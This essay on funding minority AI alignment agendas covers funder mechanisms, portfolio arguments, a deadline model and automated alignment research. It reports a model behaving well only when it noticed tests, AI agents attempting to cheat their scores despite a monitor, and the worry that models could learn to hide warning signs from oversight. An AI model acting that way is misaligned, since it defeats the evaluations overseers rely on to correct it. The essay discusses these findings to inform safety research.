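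A few areas were broader. One was estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure, which researchers on heuristic explanations are trying to do. Another was new and ambitious ideas for aligning AI far more capable than people. Researchers on a small agenda could compete for a large amount of money if their work fitted one of these areas. Otherwise, they would have had to persuade the staff that the list was incomplete.

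A list like this adds only agendas that the funder's staff already know about. It may still widen the range more than a fully open call would, if applicants would otherwise assume that the funder wants only conventional work. Coefficient Giving's choices matter more than a typical foundation's because there are so few other funders. Some people who run small safety projects complain that there is in effect only one big funder outside the companies. Arb Research lists Coefficient Giving as a backer of popular agendas such as sparse coding, but also of less mainstream ones, including guaranteed-safe AI and the three-person learning-theoretic agenda.

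### The Survival and Flourishing Fund: combining several judgements

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, appoints several advisers, called recommenders, to study the same applications. They do not have to agree. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. A recommender might highly value a tiny organisation's first $100,000, because that money would keep its only researcher employed, but see little use for anything beyond $500,000.

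The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much money it would trust each of them to direct. Software then simulates spending the budget in small steps. At each step, a recommender's money goes to whichever applicant that recommender thinks would use it best. The recommenders look at the provisional result, discuss their differences and adjust their curves. The funder makes the final decision.

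Suppose the funder has $1 million and trusts five recommenders equally, so each directs $200,000. A small agenda asks for $150,000. Four of the recommenders think it worthless, but the fifth thinks it the best application. A panel that averaged its members' scores would probably reject it. Under this method, the fifth recommender funds it in full.

The method resembles a golden ticket, but the recommender can also say how much an applicant should get. It has the same weaknesses, since a lone supporter may be mistaken and an agenda that no recommender believes in gets nothing. In the discussion between rounds, the other four can explain what they think is wrong, though this could also wear down someone who was right.

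Arb Research lists the fund as a backer of the learning-theoretic agenda, guaranteed-safe AI and a programme that studies how structure forms inside a model during training. It also lists the fund as a backer of work on fitting AI into existing human practices and institutions, which has about five people and rejects the usual idea of giving an AI system a set of goals. This is a wide range for one funder, but Arb Research does not collect figures for grants, and the same recommenders might have chosen a similar range by discussing the options as a group.

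The fund may help small agendas more by giving them a second place to apply. Arb Research lists four backers for the three people on the learning-theoretic agenda: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving, the UK AI Security Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, another British government body. If one withdrew, the other three could probably keep the work going. For brain-like AGI safety it lists only the Astera Institute, so that agenda depends on one backer, much as the agent foundations team depended on MIRI, where its two sponsors gradually lost confidence in the work.

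## Should alignment funders support agendas they think less likely to succeed

Most small alignment agendas are unlikely to succeed, and a funder can usually find a popular agenda that looks more likely to help. Funding a small agenda may still be the better use of money if it would work in the cases where the popular agendas fail.

Suppose the leading agendas have a 50 per cent chance of making advanced AI safe (the numbers here are invented). One small agenda has a 10 per cent chance, but it relies on much the same assumptions, so in 19 out of 20 cases where it succeeds, the leading agendas succeed too. It therefore adds only half a percentage point to the chance that at least one agenda works. A more unusual agenda has a 3 per cent chance, independent of the others, so it adds 1.5 points. If the two cost the same, the funder should choose the more unusual one, although it is less than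 a third as likely to succeed.

Being different is not enough, of course. An agenda with no chance of success is also independent of the others.

### Agendas that fail together

Krakovna (2017) made a similar case in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. She thought a line of research was worthwhile if it helped to cover the range of reasonable assumptions about AI. Researchers who expect advanced AI to resemble current systems tend to run experiments on those systems, while others tend to work from first principles. Researchers also disagree about whether to define a goal explicitly or let an AI system learn it from data, and whether to expect one unified agent or many separately trained parts. Krakovna valued MIRI's controversial work because no other group shared its combination of assumptions.

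Krakovna does not say how likely an assumption must be to count as reasonable, and some have become more likely since 2017. For example, progress in language models has made it easier to believe that the first dangerous systems will resemble them. A funder who gave every assumption equal weight would spend too much on the less likely ones.

Researchers have already seen a shared assumption fail, namely that a model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had fallen to zero, because the model had become much better at noticing tests and behaved well in them. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied noticing a test. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to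 about 8 per cent.

Any agenda that judges models by their behaviour in tests is vulnerable to this, so several could fail at once. The remedy came from interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, and this is the kind of insurance Krakovna had in mind. (Subtracting the pattern might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, though Nanda and colleagues doubt it.) But well over a hundred people were working on interpretability, so the case is better evidence for supporting a second large approach than for supporting a tiny one.

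### The pull of quick results

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that the field selects for easy problems whether or not they matter. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot check the answer. She comes to understand why this is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems and gets some small results. He carries on, and funders keep paying him. After some years, the field consists mostly of people like Bob.

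Companies may add to the effect. Wentworth describes an executive who hears two accounts of the danger from AI and adopts the one that lets the company keep building AI.

Wentworth assumes that most alignment research is aimed at the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. One reviewer replied that researchers are often right to choose problems they can make progress on. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones. His story therefore gives funders a reason to discount an agenda's popularity, but not to think that an unpopular agenda is better.

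People can also draw broader conclusions from a prominent organisation's verdict than its evidence justifies. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, a researcher whom MIRI had once supported wrote that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach like agent foundations was doomed. But MIRI's leaders were mainly worried about time, so anyone who expects to have more time has little reason to copy their decision.

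### The case for studying current models

Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that used to try to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In 2025 the team gave up this goal, partly because they were disappointed by the progress. They now choose problems that seem important for making AGI safe and find a task on today's models that will show whether they are making progress.

Their experience is the best argument for the change. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's activity down into recognisable concepts. They kept improving the tool's scores on technical measures but could not tell how useful the improvements were. They learned much more from trying it on practical tasks. For example, they had expected it to help build detectors that would still work on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

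A theorist working on AI that nobody has built may take much longer to find such a mistake. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay quotes Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, as saying that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning "without regular contact with reality". An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, applied this criticism to heuristic explanations in particular, arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning, the technology behind language models, had come from experiments and rough intuitions, and that progress in alignment probably would too.

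Time and talent are limited too. Nanda and colleagues think AGI may arrive fairly soon and that the first truly dangerous systems will probably look something like current language models. If so, spending years on theory about a different kind of system is a poor use of a capable person's time. Wentworth thinks such people are scarce and that the hard problems require roughly the technical knowledge of someone with a physics doctorate and some research experience. He wants to recruit more of them, but until that happens, each one who works on theory is unavailable for other work.

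Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in defence of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will still work on a different kind of AI. He also denies that ambitious work lacks feedback, because researchers can replace part of a network with their explanation of it and measure how much worse the network performs. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so there is plenty of room to record progress.

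Gao also reports some progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a mechanism of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in models trained to be easy to understand. It remains unclear how far the method will extend to ordinary models.

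One commenter on Gao's essay also argued that many practical methods could fail for the same reason. These methods look for a warning sign inside or outside the model, then train the model until the sign goes away. A capable model might learn to hide the sign instead, and the methods would all stop working. Someone who understood the mechanism would have a better chance of fixing the cause.

Nanda and colleagues accept that the biggest discoveries may come from undirected curiosity, and think some of the field should work that way. They would also keep complete reverse engineering as one bet among several. But they believe researchers already do too much curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, so an additional researcher should usually do something more practical. The disagreement is about how much of the field should pursue each approach, so it would be unfair to call them monists.

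In the comments on their essay, Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, complained that much of the field no longer aims to solve the problem. He wrote that older researchers who had given up on a science of intelligence at least knew what they had given up on, but the next generation might abandon it without ever knowing what they had abandoned. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that many people think a series of partial measures can greatly reduce the danger, and that most progress in the world happens this way.

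Researchers who disagree about what a solution would look like will also disagree about each agenda's chance of success. A funder who asks only one side will hear either that theory is a distraction, from Shah's side, or that most of the field is wasting its time, from Ngo's. Neither side has a record of making advanced AI safe that would show whose estimates are more accurate.

### Adding a deadline

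The earlier example of 20 researchers and two approaches had no deadline. We can add one by supposing that each researcher has about a 1 per cent chance a year of finding the answer if their approach is right, and that the field needs the answer within T years. An approach with n people then has a chance of success of

c(1 − e^(−knT)),

where c is the chance that the approach is right and k is 0.01. As before, A has a 60 per cent chance of being right, B has 30 per cent, and they cannot both be right.

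The same method as before gives A a lead of ln(c₁/c₂)/kT people in the best division, where c₁ belongs to A and c₂ to B. In a field of N researchers, B's share should therefore be

1/2 − ln(c₁/c₂)/(2kTN),

or zero if this is negative. The product kTN measures how much work the field can do before the deadline. With odds of 2 to 1, B should get about 33 per cent of the researchers when kTN is 2, and 15 per cent when it is 1. Below about 0.69, B should get nobody.

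| Years left | Best division of 20 researchers | Chance of an answer | Chance with everyone on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 on A, 0 on B | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 17 on A, 3 on B | 38.5% | 37.9% |
| 10 | 13 on A, 7 on B | 58.8% | 51.9% |
| 20 | 12 on A, 8 on B | 78.5% | 58.9% |

B's share falls when there is less time and rises when there are more people. Forty researchers with five years should be split between the agendas in the same proportions as 20 researchers with ten years. As more money comes into alignment, a funder should therefore worry less about backing a wrong agenda and more about leaving out a good one, provided the funder can find suitable people to support.

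With five years left, the best division is barely better than putting everyone on A, so people who expect AGI very soon lose little by ignoring B. But they may be wrong about the date. If three years and ten years are equally likely, the field does best with 15 people on A and five on B. With that split, it loses about one percentage point if the deadline is three years away and gains more than six if it is ten.

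The case for theory is weaker if it is slow to start. Suppose B has no chance of producing an answer in its first four years, because its researchers must first develop the basic ideas. Five of the 20 should still work on it if ten years are left, but nobody should if only five years are left.

These are shares of the whole field, not of one charity's budget. If companies already employ 17 people on A in the five-year case, and a charity can pay for three more, all three should work on B. Companies pay for most iterative alignment, so a charity could reasonably spend much more than 15 per cent of its own budget on agendas that companies neglect. It would first have to check that those agendas have some chance of producing results in time.

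### When research labour becomes cheap

AI systems can now do some alignment research, which might let the field do much more work before any deadline. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August, tested AI agents on fixing ten known faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score from several public tests.

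The best methods improved the models on all ten faults, and the improvements held on a test the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 human researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

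An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost under $1,000, not counting the computers that train the models. At that price, a funder could afford to run agents on every small agenda in the field.

But the agents need a score they can try to raise, and Chen and colleagues chose faults for which good tests already existed. They warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to check. Nobody has a test of progress on tiling agents. This cheap labour would therefore go mostly to problems that already have plenty of researchers.

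Some minority agendas may be easier for AI agents to work on because computers can check the results. Computers can score the predictions that researchers on heuristic explanations make about a network's behaviour. They can also check formal proofs, which might help the mathematical agendas, though this wouldn't show whether a theorem is about the right thing. A funder could pay researchers on a small agenda to turn one of its questions into a test for agents. The agents might then find a way to score well without answering the question. Chen and colleagues caught attempts to cheat in 2.4 per cent of cases, even with a monitor checking the agents' code.

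Agents also tend to choose similar methods. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used the same published technique, and on power seeking 95 per cent belonged to one family. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents quickly settled on similar ideas unless the researchers gave each one a different starting point. With different starting points they made much more progress, even though the instructions were vague.

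A funder can therefore get more variety by asking for it. Chen and colleagues ran two agents that could pursue a method only if an AI judge considered it novel enough. The same judge rated the winning methods more novel than the human ideas. The novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking, but worse on sycophancy, in simulated conversations designed to bring out those faults. Anthropic suggests that agents running many cheap experiments might succeed in directions that experienced researchers had given up on. That would directly remedy the premature loss of questions, but it is so far only a suggestion. The best method from the earlier experiment also brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a full-sized model.

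There is broader evidence that AI tools narrow what scientists study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But AI use was associated with a 4.6 per cent fall in the range of topics studied and a 22 per cent fall in engagement between scientists.

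Scientists who take up AI may have been more productive anyway, so the tools may not explain all of the difference in output. Physics World reports that the papers come from six natural sciences and date from 1980 to 2025, so most predate agents that can run their own experiments. The study does not cover alignment. Even so, a young researcher who sees colleagues who use AI publishing three times as much has a strong reason to choose a topic that suits the tools.

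When AI speeds up work on one agenda, the field may do best to move researchers to the other. Suppose that, in the five-year example, AI makes researchers on A ten times as productive and does nothing for B. The best division changes from 17 on A and 3 on B to 7 on A and 13 on B, because A now needs few people to get close to its ceiling. Researchers competing for credit might still crowd into A, so a funder would have to pay them to work on B.

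Automation also makes it harder to know how many independent opinions a field has. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that agents built on the same model may share its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence. He recommends spreading research over competing approaches and choosing reviewers from different model families. In Chen and colleagues' study, the same model did the research and monitored it for cheating. Copies of one model might all overlook the same thing, even if each worked on a different agenda.

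### What a funder can buy

The cheapest way to preserve an alignment agenda is an archive, and AI may be making archives more useful. When Chen and colleagues removed the AI agents' survey of earlier sycophancy research, the agents achieved about 21 per cent of the possible improvement instead of 29. They tried this only once, so the difference could be chance. The survey was more practical than most papers because its entries described when a method would or would not help and listed the steps to repeat it.

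A good archive for a small agenda would include what its researchers tried without success and why they thought the question mattered. Such an archive costs so little that it is worth making for almost any serious agenda, including one the funder expects to fail. The chance that somebody may want an old idea again is a reason to keep an archive, but not to do much more. Readers also need a reason to look in the archive, since nearly all the agents that had a survey of many methods still chose the most popular one.

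The next level is to pay a few people who know the agenda well. There is no agreement about what would solve alignment, and Ngo worries that a generation may forget what it gave up. If opinion changes, somebody has to be able to explain and teach the alternative. Wentworth has tried to train people for this kind of work and found no substitute for years of technical study. R, the cost of rebuilding in the earlier calculation about closing a programme, is therefore large. If training replacements takes five years and AGI is five years away, a closed agenda can't be rebuilt in time.

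Skilled people may become more valuable as agents produce more research. Anthropic expects the hard part to be judging results, not generating ideas. An agent might produce a hundred pages on tiling, and only someone who understood the original problem could tell whether they were useful. Keeping a few such people at work would cost funders only a handful of salaries. The grants should run for several years, because people who must show results every few months will end up choosing problems that give quick results.

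A full programme has enough researchers to develop an agenda into something engineers can use. The possibility that the leading agendas may fail together is a reason to fund a rival at this level, since a backup that exists only on paper is little help if the leading methods stop working next year. This level of funding also depends most on the deadline. The funder needs to believe that the agenda could succeed where the others fail, and in time, with the people available.

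Complete reverse engineering is one of the stronger candidates for a full programme among the agendas discussed here, because it rests on different assumptions from iterative alignment and researchers have ways to measure its progress. Tiling agents is a weaker candidate for now. A funder who expects AGI within a few years could pay the researchers already working on it to continue and to write down what they know, and expand the agenda only if somebody finds a way to test the theory.
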